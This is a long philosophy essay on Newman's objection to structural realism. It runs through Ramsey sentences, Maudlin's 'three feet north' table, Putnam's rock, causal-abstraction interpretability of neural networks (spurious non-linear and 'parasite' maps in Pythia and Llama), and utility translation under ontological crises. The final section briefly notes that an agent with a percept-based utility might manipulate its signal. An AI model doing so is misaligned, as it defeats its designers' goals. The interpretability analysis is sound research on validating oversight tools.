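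Laws may depend on naturalness in a second way. On the *best-system* account, which Sider discusses in *Accept no substitutes*, the laws of nature are the members of the system of truths that best balances simplicity and strength. Lewis, who held a version of this account, noticed that it fails if we may use any predicate. We can take a complicated theory, invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds, and replace the theory with "everything is F". This is as strong as the theory and could hardly be simpler. Lewis therefore allowed only predicates for natural properties. If he was right, "it is physically necessary that" presupposes the distinction that Melia and Saatsi hoped to avoid.

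Smithson raises a different problem. Structural realists want to believe only what is likely to survive a change of theory, but scientists have often changed their minds about what is necessary. Newton's law of gravitation once seemed to hold of any two massive bodies, but physicists now know that it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Before quantum mechanics, they also thought that a measurement on one particle could not depend on a measurement on another if no signal could travel between them in time.

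He also asks how a structural realist would choose the right operator. The connection between an electron's spin and the force on it in a magnetic field holds by physical law, whereas the connection between being water and being H₂O is necessary in a stricter sense. Someone who knew only the Ramsey sentence could not tell which kind of necessity was involved. The objection is fair, but a structural realist could partly answer it by using the weakest operator throughout.

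### When two theories have the same structure

Dewar (2017), in the later version of *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that the Ramsey sentence would misrepresent a theory's structural content even if critics let the structural realist restrict his variables however he likes. If the Ramsey sentence captured that content, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Dewar finds this condition either too strict or too lenient, depending on which properties the variables can take as values.

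The restriction is too strict if logic places no conditions on which properties are eligible. If we define G as "not F", then "something is F" and "something is not G" are the same theory in different words. Their Ramsey sentences are "there is an eligible property that something has" and "there is an eligible property that something lacks". In a world where the only eligible property is one that everything has, the first sentence is true and the second is false. This should trouble a structural realist, who hopes that successive theories can share a structure even when they start from different basic concepts.

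We can repair this by requiring that any property definable from eligible ones is also eligible, but the condition is then too lenient. The theory that every Q is an R has the Ramsey sentence "there are eligible properties X and Y such that every X is a Y", which is true in any world because X and Y can be the same property. If "electron" and "negatively charged" are both theoretical terms, the theory that every electron is negatively charged would therefore have the same structural content as a tautology. Adding "it is physically necessary that" before "every X is a Y" makes no difference, because every X is necessarily an X.

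The earlier draft traces the trouble to how these theories translate into each other. Let the tautology be "everything is P or not P". We can translate both Q and R as P, and translate P back as Q. Each translation turns one theory's truths into truths of the other, but translating R into P and back gives Q. Two theories are equivalent in a more demanding sense when each translation undoes the other. Ramsey sentences do not capture this difference, even with added restrictions and operators. Dewar's draft suggests that structural realists should say when two theories have the same structure, rather than look for a sentence that contains a theory's structure.

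This is a serious objection to Ramsey sentences, but it does not revive Newman's objection. The claim that some natural relation arranges ten particles in a circle still rules out almost every arrangement, whether or not Ramsey sentences reliably show when two theories are equivalent.

### Three feet north

An example from the philosophy of quantum mechanics tests whether lawfulness is enough to make a correspondence significant. Physicists represent the state of N particles with a wave function, which is defined on a space of 3N dimensions. David Albert and others hold that this space is the fundamental one, so they have to explain how there can be tables and chairs in three dimensions. Sider, in *3D in high-D*, quotes Albert's answer that being a rock or a tree is just having "a certain causal profile". Chen (2017) explains in *Our Fundamental Physical Space* that, on this view, if we can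 map the fundamental quantities to others that would behave just as tables do, in both actual and hypothetical circumstances, then those others are real tables.

Tim Maudlin objected with an example that *The Point of Primitive Ontology* (2022) quotes in full. He maps each particle in an ordinary world to the point exactly three feet north of it, with north defined by the line from the centre of the earth to the Pole Star. The points that correspond to a table's particles have the same geometrical arrangement as the table and move as it moves. By Albert's standard, there should then be a second table three feet north of every table, and a second person with a headache three feet north of everyone who has one. Maudlin thinks it obvious that there is not. Chen notes that John Hawthorne made the same objection independently in *A metaphysician looks at the Everett interpretation* (2010). Chen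 also notes that there are infinitely many such mappings, such as one to the points five feet west.

The displaced table passes most of the tests so far. One short definition covers every possible situation, so it is not a patchwork. It also preserves law-like dependence. If someone pushed the table, the displaced table would move too, and this is at least as certain as any law of physics. The relations among the displaced points are pushed-forward relations, but the mapping that produces them is simple and regular.

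Nothing happens three feet north *because of* anything there. The real cup stays up because of the table under it, whereas the displaced cup stays up only because the real one does. Someone who learns that the points in a patch of empty air have the structure of a table under some lawful relation has learned something true and perhaps useful about the table to the south, but nothing about what is in the air.

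Chen considers several ways to defend Albert's view. If space is nothing more than the distances between objects, the displaced world might be the ordinary one described differently, since all the distances are the same. Chen finds this reply the most promising, but points out that space could have been something more, in which case there would be far too many tables. Another reply allows only mappings between different spaces, which excludes a mapping from three-dimensional space to itself. Chen calls this restriction ad hoc, and it also fails, because we can map the large space to the ordinary one and then shift the result three feet north.

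A third reply is that the mapping must be an identity. *Functionalising the wavefunction* (2022) develops this version, on which a wave function that behaves in the right way *is* a three-dimensional object. This leaves no extra objects to multiply, and a table cannot be identical with two different things. But this reply seems to get the order of argument wrong, because we are supposed to derive the identity from something's playing the role of a table. If the displaced table plays that role equally well, the derivation fails. If it doesn't, we need to know why, and the reason cannot be how it would behave in other circumstances, since both tables would behave the same way.

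In *Grounded Shadows, Groundless Ghosts*, Rubenstein (2022) argues that critics have overstated how arbitrary these mappings are, and that any remaining arbitrariness also affects theories with a three-dimensional fundamental space. He may be right that Maudlin's example does not decide between the two views of quantum mechanics, but the example still shows that a mapping can preserve every law-like dependence and provide no information about the things it maps to.

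### Relations that explain success

Smithson's own answer to Newman draws on the no-miracles argument, which leads many people to structural realism. Fresnel's theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. According to the argument, this would be an extraordinary coincidence unless unobservable relations with roughly the structure Fresnel described had caused the spot. A structural realist who accepts the argument believes both that some relations have this structure and that the argument supports the existence of those relations. Newman's arbitrary relations fail the second condition because they have nothing to do with the success of the prediction.

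Smithson shows how to put the condition into a Ramsey sentence, using a simple theory of inheritance in pea plants on which any plant with a "tall" gene is tall. The amended Ramsey sentence is that there is some property of genes such that any plant with a gene of that kind is tall, *and the no-miracles argument gives direct evidence for this*. The added words must keep their meaning, because if we replaced them with another variable, we could choose a value for it that made the sentence trivial again.

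The word "direct" is there to meet an objection. If a theory's success is evidence that certain unobservable things exist, it is also evidence about how many there are, and their number guarantees that relations of every structure hold among them. Smithson replies with an analogy. Astronomers with evidence for a particular arrangement of planets can infer that there are eight. They can then define any relations they like on the planets, but their observations support those relations only indirectly.

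This restriction applies to unobserved things and excludes a great deal. Smithson presents it as more modest than the alternatives because it involves no claims about naturalness or about how unobservable relations depend on one another, but that is doubtful. The no-miracles argument supports Fresnel's relations over their pushed-forward rivals because only Fresnel's relations would causally explain the bright spot, and explanation was one of the connections that Melia and Saatsi wanted to express with their operators. Smithson is therefore proposing that some relations with the right structure *explain* what we observe, and the evidence is our reason to believe this.

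Understood this way, the proposal handles Maudlin's example better than lawfulness does. Waves three feet north of the real ones would be just as regular, but they would not produce the spot. However, the proposal now depends entirely on the no-miracles argument, as Smithson acknowledges. Van Fraassen holds that successful theories need no such explanation, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. Alan Musgrave replied that this explains why the theories we still have are successful, but not why any particular one of them is.

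### What a structural realist can afford

Each of these proposals requires some knowledge of unobserved relations that is not purely structural. By Tarski's test, this is unavoidable, because a purely structural restriction would leave only a claim about the number of objects. Bueno and Meier accept this and give up pure structuralism, which they think makes little sense anyway because it provides no way to say what a structure is a structure of. Smithson says critics have taken the slogan "only structure" much too literally.

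Dewar suggests in a 2016 draft that structural realists may concede less than it seems when they treat some relations as privileged. Someone who knows only the structure of a mathematical group (a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third) still knows that some sets of triples are special, namely those that record the results of the rule. Knowing a structure consists partly in knowing that some relations are privileged, so this knowledge should be open to a structural realist. This is correct about groups, but a mathematician can stipulate that a set of triples is special, and nobody can do that for electrons. A structural realist needs a reason beyond the electrons' structure to believe that some relations among them are privileged.

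Whether he can consistently hold such a belief depends on why he became a structural realist. On the strict reading of his doctrine, Russell could not, because being natural, lawful or explanatory is not a mathematical property.

Worrall's reason was that theories change. He can accept extra content if it is likely to survive the next change, and some of it probably is. Fresnel's belief in an elastic ether did not survive, but the claim that *some* natural relation or quantity obeys his equations survived at least approximately, because on Maxwell's theory the strengths of electric and magnetic fields obey them. A realist who made only this claim in the mid-1820s would not have had to withdraw it, and the no-miracles argument would have given him a reason to make it.

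Such claims can still be false. If Melia and Saatsi are right that being hot is disjunctive, then someone who inferred from the behaviour of thermometers that a single natural property lay behind it was mistaken. They would have been less likely to be wrong if they had inferred only a fairly natural property. But the more properties they allow, the more likely it is that one of them will fit whatever the world is like, and the less they claim to know.

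## Causal conditions on a mapping: from rocks that compute to neural networks

According to *computational functionalism*, to have a mind is to run the right program, whether on neurons or on silicon. Functionalists therefore have to explain what it is for a physical thing to run a program. The obvious explanation is that the thing's states correspond to the program's states and follow one another in the same order. Putnam, who had helped found functionalism, argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost everything meets this condition. He concluded that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*), which would mean that a rock runs every program that a brain does.

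### Putnam's rock

A *finite automaton* is a list of states with a rule for which state comes next. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and no input or output. Each state leads to the other, so starting from A, it runs ABABABA over seven steps. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs Putnam's test for implementation. On this test, a system implements the automaton if we can map its physical states to the automaton's states so that being in one physical state causes the system to enter another that maps to the automaton's next state.

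Consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity reach it from surroundings that never stop changing. Let s₁ be the set of total states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. So no total state belongs to two of these sets.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
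|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can define physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock alternates between *a* and *b* just as the automaton alternates between A and B. For an automaton that runs ABCABCA, we would group s₁ with s₄ and s₇, s₂ with s₅, and s₃ with s₆. For a longer run, we would cut the seven minutes into shorter intervals.

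The argument that a rock implements an automaton applies Newman's construction to a sequence. We pair each of the rock's states with a step of the automaton and give it that step's label, which we can do whatever the rock is like. John Searle similarly argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers relies on causation rather than on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state. Whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could settle it.

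### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues that in a real implementation, the system would go into *b* if it were in *a*, however it had come to be in *a*. The rock fails this test because we built *a* and *b* from the states it happened to pass through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither. Putnam had argued that being in *a* determines the move to *b*, but only by taking as given everything that would reach the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers replies that this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state is fixed.

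An automaton may also have states that it does not enter on a particular run. Suppose ours has two more, C and D, and that C leads to D and D leads to A. An implementation must have a physical state that corresponds to C, and if the system were in that state, it would have to go to the one that corresponds to D. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical state to C. It matches only one run of the automaton, much as a film of a chess game shows the moves that were played but not how the players would have answered others.

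Even so, Chalmers admits that very simple objects pass this stricter test. Suppose a system contains a *clock*, which runs reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which stays wherever someone sets it. We label the successive clock states A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and C, D, A, B and so on when it is at 2. C is then the state in which the clock is at its first position and the dial is at 2, and a system in that state would reliably go on to D. We can label the system's states in this way to match any automaton without input, as long as the clock does not run out. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor.

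If an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on what it receives. Putnam argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those inputs and outputs, which would reduce functionalism to behaviourism. Chalmers finds this nearly true. He compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. Suppose we add to the simple machine a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. We can calculate which state the prime-tester would have reached after each series, and label the corresponding memory state with it. The simple machine then implements the prime-tester, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

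### Separate parts

Chalmers addresses this problem by using automata whose states have components, as a computer's memory has cells. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Each region must also respond correctly to every combination of states that the regions could be in, including combinations that never occur.

This makes the memory trick require enormous records. Suppose there are three regions, each with a record of its own past. Under the automaton's rule, the next state of the first component may depend on the other two. If the other two regions had been in different states, the first should then have gone into a state with a different label, but its record would have been the same. The only solution is for every region to record the states of all three. The records then triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷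 times their original length. No physical object could sustain this growth. Even if one could, Chalmers thinks it should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition but leaves the details open.

The regions have to be separate. Chalmers shows that if any property of the whole system could serve as a component, requiring components would add no constraint beyond those on automata whose states have no parts. He concedes that his condition may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can store the same variable in different places at different times.

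### Matching interventions

We can rarely check what a rock or a brain would have done under different conditions. This is easier with an artificial neural network, because researchers can set any part of it to any value and run it again. A network consists of layers of *neurons*, units that each hold a number, and each layer computes its numbers from the previous layer's. To find out which algorithm a network uses, researchers often rely on *causal abstraction*, which requires interventions on the network to match interventions on the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) present it as a more precise version of the idea that implementation means mirroring causal structure.

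They illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. A participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The answer is yes for two circles and two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and yes for a circle with a square and a smile with a frown, because neither pair does. The answer is no for two circles and a smile with a frown. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair match (variable B₁) and whether the second pair match (B₂), and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.

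Suppose we think that certain neurons hold the value of B₁. We can test this with an *interchange intervention*:

1. Choose a base input, such as two circles and two smiling faces, and a source input in which the first pair do not match.
2. Run the network on the source input and note the values of those neurons.
3. Run it on the base input, but overwrite the neurons with the values from the source.
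4. Make the same change in the algorithm by switching B₁ from "match" to "no match". The algorithm now answers no. Check whether the network does too.

The share of such swaps in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. The full definition of causal abstraction covers internal states as well as answers. For each intervention i in the chosen set on the network L, there must be a corresponding intervention ω(i) on the algorithm H such that

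τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as intervening on the algorithm.

In a network built by hand, B₁ may correspond to a particular group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe one in which two neurons hold max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two inputs. These neurons have equal values exactly when the inputs match. Trained networks tend to spread information over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work looked for groups of neurons that held B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on this task and found none. The researchers did find the variables when they rotated the space of activity, replacing the neurons' values with new coordinates that are each a weighted sum of those values.

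A function that re-describes activity in this way is an *alignment map*. It has to be invertible so that, after a swap in the new coordinates, we can convert back to neuron activations and run the rest of the network. A coordinate can mix every neuron in a layer, so we give up Chalmers's condition that each component has its own region.

Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows what this can allow. A circuit has two intermediate units, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair of pictures match. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁. We can re-describe the circuit by letting B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be yes when D₁ and D₂ agree. In ordinary runs, B₂ is yes exactly when the second pair match.

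Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so D₁ is yes and D₂ is no. Then B₁ is yes and B₂ is no. We change B₁ to no, leave B₂ alone and convert back. D₁ is now no. B₂ is still no, which means D₁ and D₂ disagree, so D₂ must be yes. The circuit therefore answers yes, as the algorithm does when neither pair matches. Every other swap also gives the algorithm's answer, even though D₁ has no effect on the circuit's answers. The answer changed here because the alignment map changed D₂.

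Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove which re-descriptions avoid this kind of problem. They start with coordinates grouped into blocks, each block standing for one concept. Recoding each block separately and then rearranging the coordinates preserves every such correspondence. Any other invertible re-description breaks at least one, though it may preserve others. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the circuit, the re-description turns setting one variable to a constant into copying the value of another. Their result makes Chalmers's demand for separate parts precise, but someone still has to specify the blocks.

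### Any algorithm in any network that solves the task

If we put no limit on alignment maps, causal abstraction becomes almost as easy to satisfy as Putnam's test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
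2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activity would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is big enough to assign each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

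The theorem covers interventions that use only values arising from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. A version of the matching task with only two possible pictures in each position, and so 16 inputs, illustrates the proof. Suppose the algorithm first computes B₁ and then gets the answer in a single step from B₁ and the second pair.

By assumption 2, we can tell from a layer's activity which of the 16 inputs the network received. We choose new coordinates for the layer so that each coordinate alone has a different value for each input. This is possible even with a countably infinite set of inputs, because the real numbers are uncountable. One coordinate stands for B₁. To read B₁ from it, we find the input that its value belongs to and look up whether the first pair in that input match.

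A swap takes this coordinate from the source input and the rest from the base input, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. In 16 of these, the source and base are the same input, so the network runs as usual and gives the right answer by assumption 5. The other 240 never occur in ordinary runs, so we can choose which patterns of activity they stand for. The algorithm answers yes to 120 of them and no to the other 120. We convert each one back into an unused pattern of activity that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm. By assumption 3 such patterns exist, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are always enough of them. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

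The alignment map therefore contains the algorithm, and after a swap the network only has to be able to give each possible answer. The result closely resembles Ketland's theorem that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is right about observable things and there are enough unobservable ones. Similarly, a network implements an algorithm if it gives the right answers, has enough neurons and meets some technical conditions. Putnam's claim that functionalism reduces to behaviourism is thus nearly true of networks as well.

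Geiger and colleagues suggest that the theorem plausibly affects all earlier causal accounts of implementation. That seems too strong for Chalmers's account, because he required separate regions and the proof uses coordinates that each depend on a whole layer. But his condition would also exclude the trained network in which B₁ and B₂ appeared only after a rotation. Researchers who want to count that network as implementing the algorithm need a condition weaker than separate regions but stronger than invertibility.

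### Networks that never learned the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps. They kept the networks fixed and adjusted each map until the network's answers after swaps matched the algorithm's. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps (essentially rotations) and flexible non-linear maps.

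The first experiments used the matching task and a small three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy for B₁ and B₂ fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier research had found. This suggested that the network held these variables in its earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random connections.

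The experiments found no accurate map for one algorithm, which copies the first picture into a variable and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed near 50%, about chance level, with every kind of map. Geiger and colleagues cite this kind of difficulty as a sign of how complex the required maps are, but the same experiments found good maps for the other two algorithms. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their maps, because their further tests suggested that the first picture could be recovered from the network's activity.

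They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, but those with 31 and 70 million never do. A flexible map nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and its accuracy on randomly initialised models was 100%.

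A model that gets the task wrong can still pass a test of how it solves the task, because the map can supply the ability that the model lacks. A swap usually creates a pattern of activity that the model would not produce by itself, and the map was trained to select patterns that lead to the right name.

Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout, but one- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust the linear maps here, but that they cannot justify the inclination formally. They call the underlying problem the non-linear representation dilemma.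 Researchers who use only linear maps may miss what a network really does, but those who allow any map will find whatever they are looking for.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They adopt a view of causal explanation on which explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what it would do if things were different. Any alignment map, however contrived, provides this knowledge, because anyone who has the map can set B₁ without disturbing B₂ and predict the network's answer. They therefore count even the circuit that ignores D₁ as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense.

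They argue that some true claims of this kind do not explain much. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child does well at the matching task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we expect her to succeed with arrows. If she fails, we conclude that she was not using the general algorithm. Similarly, a good mapping from a network to an algorithm should still work for inputs that were not used to find it.

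Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Their maps had worked on new sentences that used names from training, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used entirely different names. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than how the model distinguishes a giver from a receiver.

Geiger and colleagues are right to want more than the minimal notion, because it adds little to the observation that a network solves its task. It also causes trouble for their suggestion that a part of a network represents "these two faces match" because of its causal role in the algorithm. If every large enough network that solves the task implements every algorithm for it, such roles are too easy to find. They recognise this problem, and hope that the mappings that generalise will be the ones whose variables are "native to how the system works". This brings back something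 like naturalness, but we can test whether a mapping generalises.

### A neuron connected to nothing

The general theorem no longer applies when alignment maps must be linear, but this restriction does not exclude every spurious match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed how a linear map can join two unrelated features of a network.

Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"), and a direction in its activity controls this. The model produces a plural verb when n, the activity along that direction, is positive, and a singular verb when n is negative. If we add a neuron g that holds −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but connect it to nothing later in the network, the model behaves exactly as before. The subject's gender still has no effect on whether the verb is plural.

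We can still find a linear map that suggests it does. As an illustration, let the new coordinates be u = g and v = n − 2g. For a sentence about one man, g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1 and v = 1. For a sentence about one woman, g = 1, so u = 1. If we put the u from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man and leave v alone, converting back gives n = v + 2u = 3, and the verb becomes plural. A swap in the other direction gives n = −5, which keeps the verb singular. Both results are what we would expect if masculine subjects took singular verbs and feminine subjects took plural ones.

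Neuron g still affects nothing. The verb changed because v combines g with n, so holding v fixed while changing g forces n to change. The paper calls such a combination a *parasite feature*. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and the inputs are clustered tightly enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation suffices.

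Real models do not need an added neuron. The researchers took a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained a map that rotates the whole activation space, then applies another linear map to only two coordinates. On sentences not used in training, swapping the resulting variable made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, since the model does not normally write "the woman are". Another case is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the units to the tens and get 91. If a language model does the same, replacing the carry in this sum with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers had looked for such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but it could not be found with rotations. A search with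 the slightly more flexible map did find a variable that changed the answers in the expected way.

The researchers then removed the two coordinates that the map had singled out. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average, so the model hardly needs this variable to add. The researchers acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop alone does not show that the model normally ignores the variable. But they could also link the same distinction between sums to changes of amounts other than ten, which have nothing to do with carrying. Llama may still carry digits in some other way.

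### Simple maps and maps that generalise

Requiring simple maps leaves fewer to choose from, and requiring maps to generalise to new cases adds tests, so both make it harder for a match to arise by luck. Suppose that a researcher can choose from about a thousand maps, and that a map with no real connection to the network has an even chance of passing each swap, independently of the other swaps. After ten swaps, we would expect about one of the thousand to have passed every time by luck. After thirty, the chance that any map has done so is about one in a million. But if the researcher can choose from a billion maps, we would again expect about one to pass all thirty by luck. Newman's demand for evidence about which relations count rested on the same reasoning.

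However, the tests must really be new. If a thousand sentences reuse the same few names, they are not a thousand independent tests, because the map may have been fitted to those names.

Deciding what counts as simple is harder. Linear maps have a better claim than most, because each layer of a network takes weighted sums of the neurons before it and can therefore easily use information stored linearly. But some small networks store sequences in a non-linear way, so a ban on non-linear maps would sometimes rule out the correct map. There is also no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. A practical check is to try the same kind of map on an untrained network. If it reaches 100% accuracy there, as the flexible maps did with Pythia, then 100% on a trained network is no evidence of what the network learned.

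The problem is much smaller when we fix the map in advance. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, collected ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a processor, for which the right high-level description and map are known. They altered the descriptions, the systems or the maps so that the match was wrong. Their test also disturbs the parts of a system that a description leaves out, to check that these make no difference. It detected all six kinds of error in their controlled experiments, whereas interchange-intervention accuracy detected two. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems. A claim of shared structure can therefore fail when the map is fixed, but the researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

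Neither simplicity nor generalisation fully solves the problem of parasite features. The map that tied verbs to gender was nearly as simple as a rotation, and it worked on new sentences. Any sentence that has the two directions will give the same result, so the map's success was not due to luck or memorised examples. The map is like Maudlin's table three feet north of the real one, which behaves with perfect regularity but has no effects of its own.

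Such a match plays no role in producing the network's ordinary behaviour. Requiring such a role is close to Smithson's condition that the right relations are those that explain a theory's success. Removing the variable tests for this role imperfectly, and another test is to look at mistakes. If a model uses a carry variable and the variable has the wrong value, the model should tend to get the sum wrong, usually by ten. If the variable is parasitic, its errors should have no such connection with the model's errors. Geiger and colleagues' demand for prediction would then count against parasitic features too, provided that it covers what a network does when nobody intervenes. Llama gets so few two-digit sums wrong that harder sums would probably make a better test.

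## Carrying a utility function across an isomorphism

Suppose a programmer builds an agent that models the world with classical physics. She gives it a utility function for keeping a room at a certain temperature, and she defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Later the agent replaces its world model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its utility function now assigns no number to any state in the new model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis* and proposed to resolve it by comparing the structure of the two models.

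One could avoid the problem by defining the utility function on the agent's percepts alone, since the possible sequences of percepts stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because people who build agents usually care about what happens in the environment. A signal that reaches the agent is only a proxy for that, and the agent might try to manipulate it.

Let M be the old model, N the new one, and U the utility function on the states of M. A translation map φ assigns a state of M to each state of N. The new utility of a state x in N is U(φ(x)), the utility of the old state corresponding to x. The map runs from the new model to the old one because the agent needs a utility for every state it now considers possible.

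In the simplest case, M and N are isomorphic. De Blanc admits that the agent would then have no reason to change models, but the case is a good test because the two structures match perfectly. If structure does not determine the translation here, it is unlikely to do so when the match is rougher.

### How many translations there are

Suppose there is at least one isomorphism φ from N to M. We can count the translated utility functions in three steps.

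1. Let ψ be any isomorphism from N to M. Going from M back to N along φ, and then forward again along ψ, takes us from M to itself and preserves every relation. This round trip is therefore an automorphism of M, which we can call α, and ψ(x) = α(φ(x)). Conversely, φ followed by any automorphism of M is an isomorphism. So there are exactly as many isomorphisms as M has automorphisms.
2. Each automorphism α gives a translated utility function, U(α(φ(x))).
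3. Two automorphisms α and β give the same function exactly when U(α(m)) = U(β(m)) for every state m of M. This is so exactly when undoing β and then applying α leaves U unchanged. Each function therefore comes from as many automorphisms as there are automorphisms that leave U unchanged.

If |Aut(M, U)| is the number of automorphisms of M that leave U unchanged, the number of different translated utility functions is

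|Aut(M)| / |Aut(M, U)|.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves the first step for decision problems in which the agents, states, actions and observations can all be renamed.

The translation is unique exactly when U assigns the same utility to any two states related by an automorphism of M.

In a game from the same paper, two players each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The players know the payoffs but have no shared names for the levers. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to permute the nine equal levers without changing the game. If the payoffs count as part of the structure, the goal of pulling the 0.9 lever has only one translation, while the goal of pulling lever 4, one of the nine, has 9!/8! = 9.

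Treutlein and colleagues require isomorphisms to preserve rewards, so every isomorphism carries the rewards across correctly. Making utilities part of the structure in this way doesn't remove the ambiguity here, because N must already have utilities, and the agent lacks them.

The agent also would not notice that it had chosen the wrong translation. Treutlein and colleagues prove that carrying a policy (a rule for choosing actions) across an isomorphism does not change its expected reward. If the maps also match the starting states, the agent can therefore expect to do equally well under every translation of U, judged by that translation.

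So far, we have taken the relations of N as given. If the agent may choose them afterwards, Newman's theorem applies. Every one-to-one pairing of N with M is then an isomorphism, and the old model constrains only the number of states. If M has n states that all differ in utility, there are n! ways to translate the utility function. If one state is best and the others are equally bad, there are n ways, and the agent could count its current state as the best one. This would not make its predictions worse, since it could keep using N's ordinary relations to predict and use the chosen ones only to translate its goal.

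### A corridor with four cells

In de Blanc's example, an agent can move left or right in a corridor with four cells. It stays where it is if it tries to go past either end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, so the two middle cells look alike to it. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

De Blanc translated this goal to a corridor with five cells. Translating it to an exact copy of the original corridor shows more clearly what each kind of information contributes. We can number the original cells 1 to 4 and letter the copy's cells a to d, both from left to right. The intended translation gives d a utility of 1 and the other three cells 0.

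If φ can be any one-to-one pairing, there are 24 maps. Six of them pair cell 4 with any given cell of the copy, so there are 24/6 = 4 translated utility functions, one for each cell where the goal might end up.

Suppose instead that φ has to match what the agent sees. Then φ must pair a with 1 and d with 4, but it can pair b and c with 2 and 3 in either order. This leaves two maps, but both put the goal in d, so there is only one utility function.

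Now suppose φ has to match only the transitions, and actions can be renamed, so that "left" in one model can correspond to "right" in the other. An action can leave the agent in place only at the ends, so φ must pair ends with ends, and that pairing determines how the middle cells are paired. One possible map pairs a, b, c and d with 1, 2, 3 and 4. The other pairs them with 4, 3, 2 and 1, which puts the goal at the left end.

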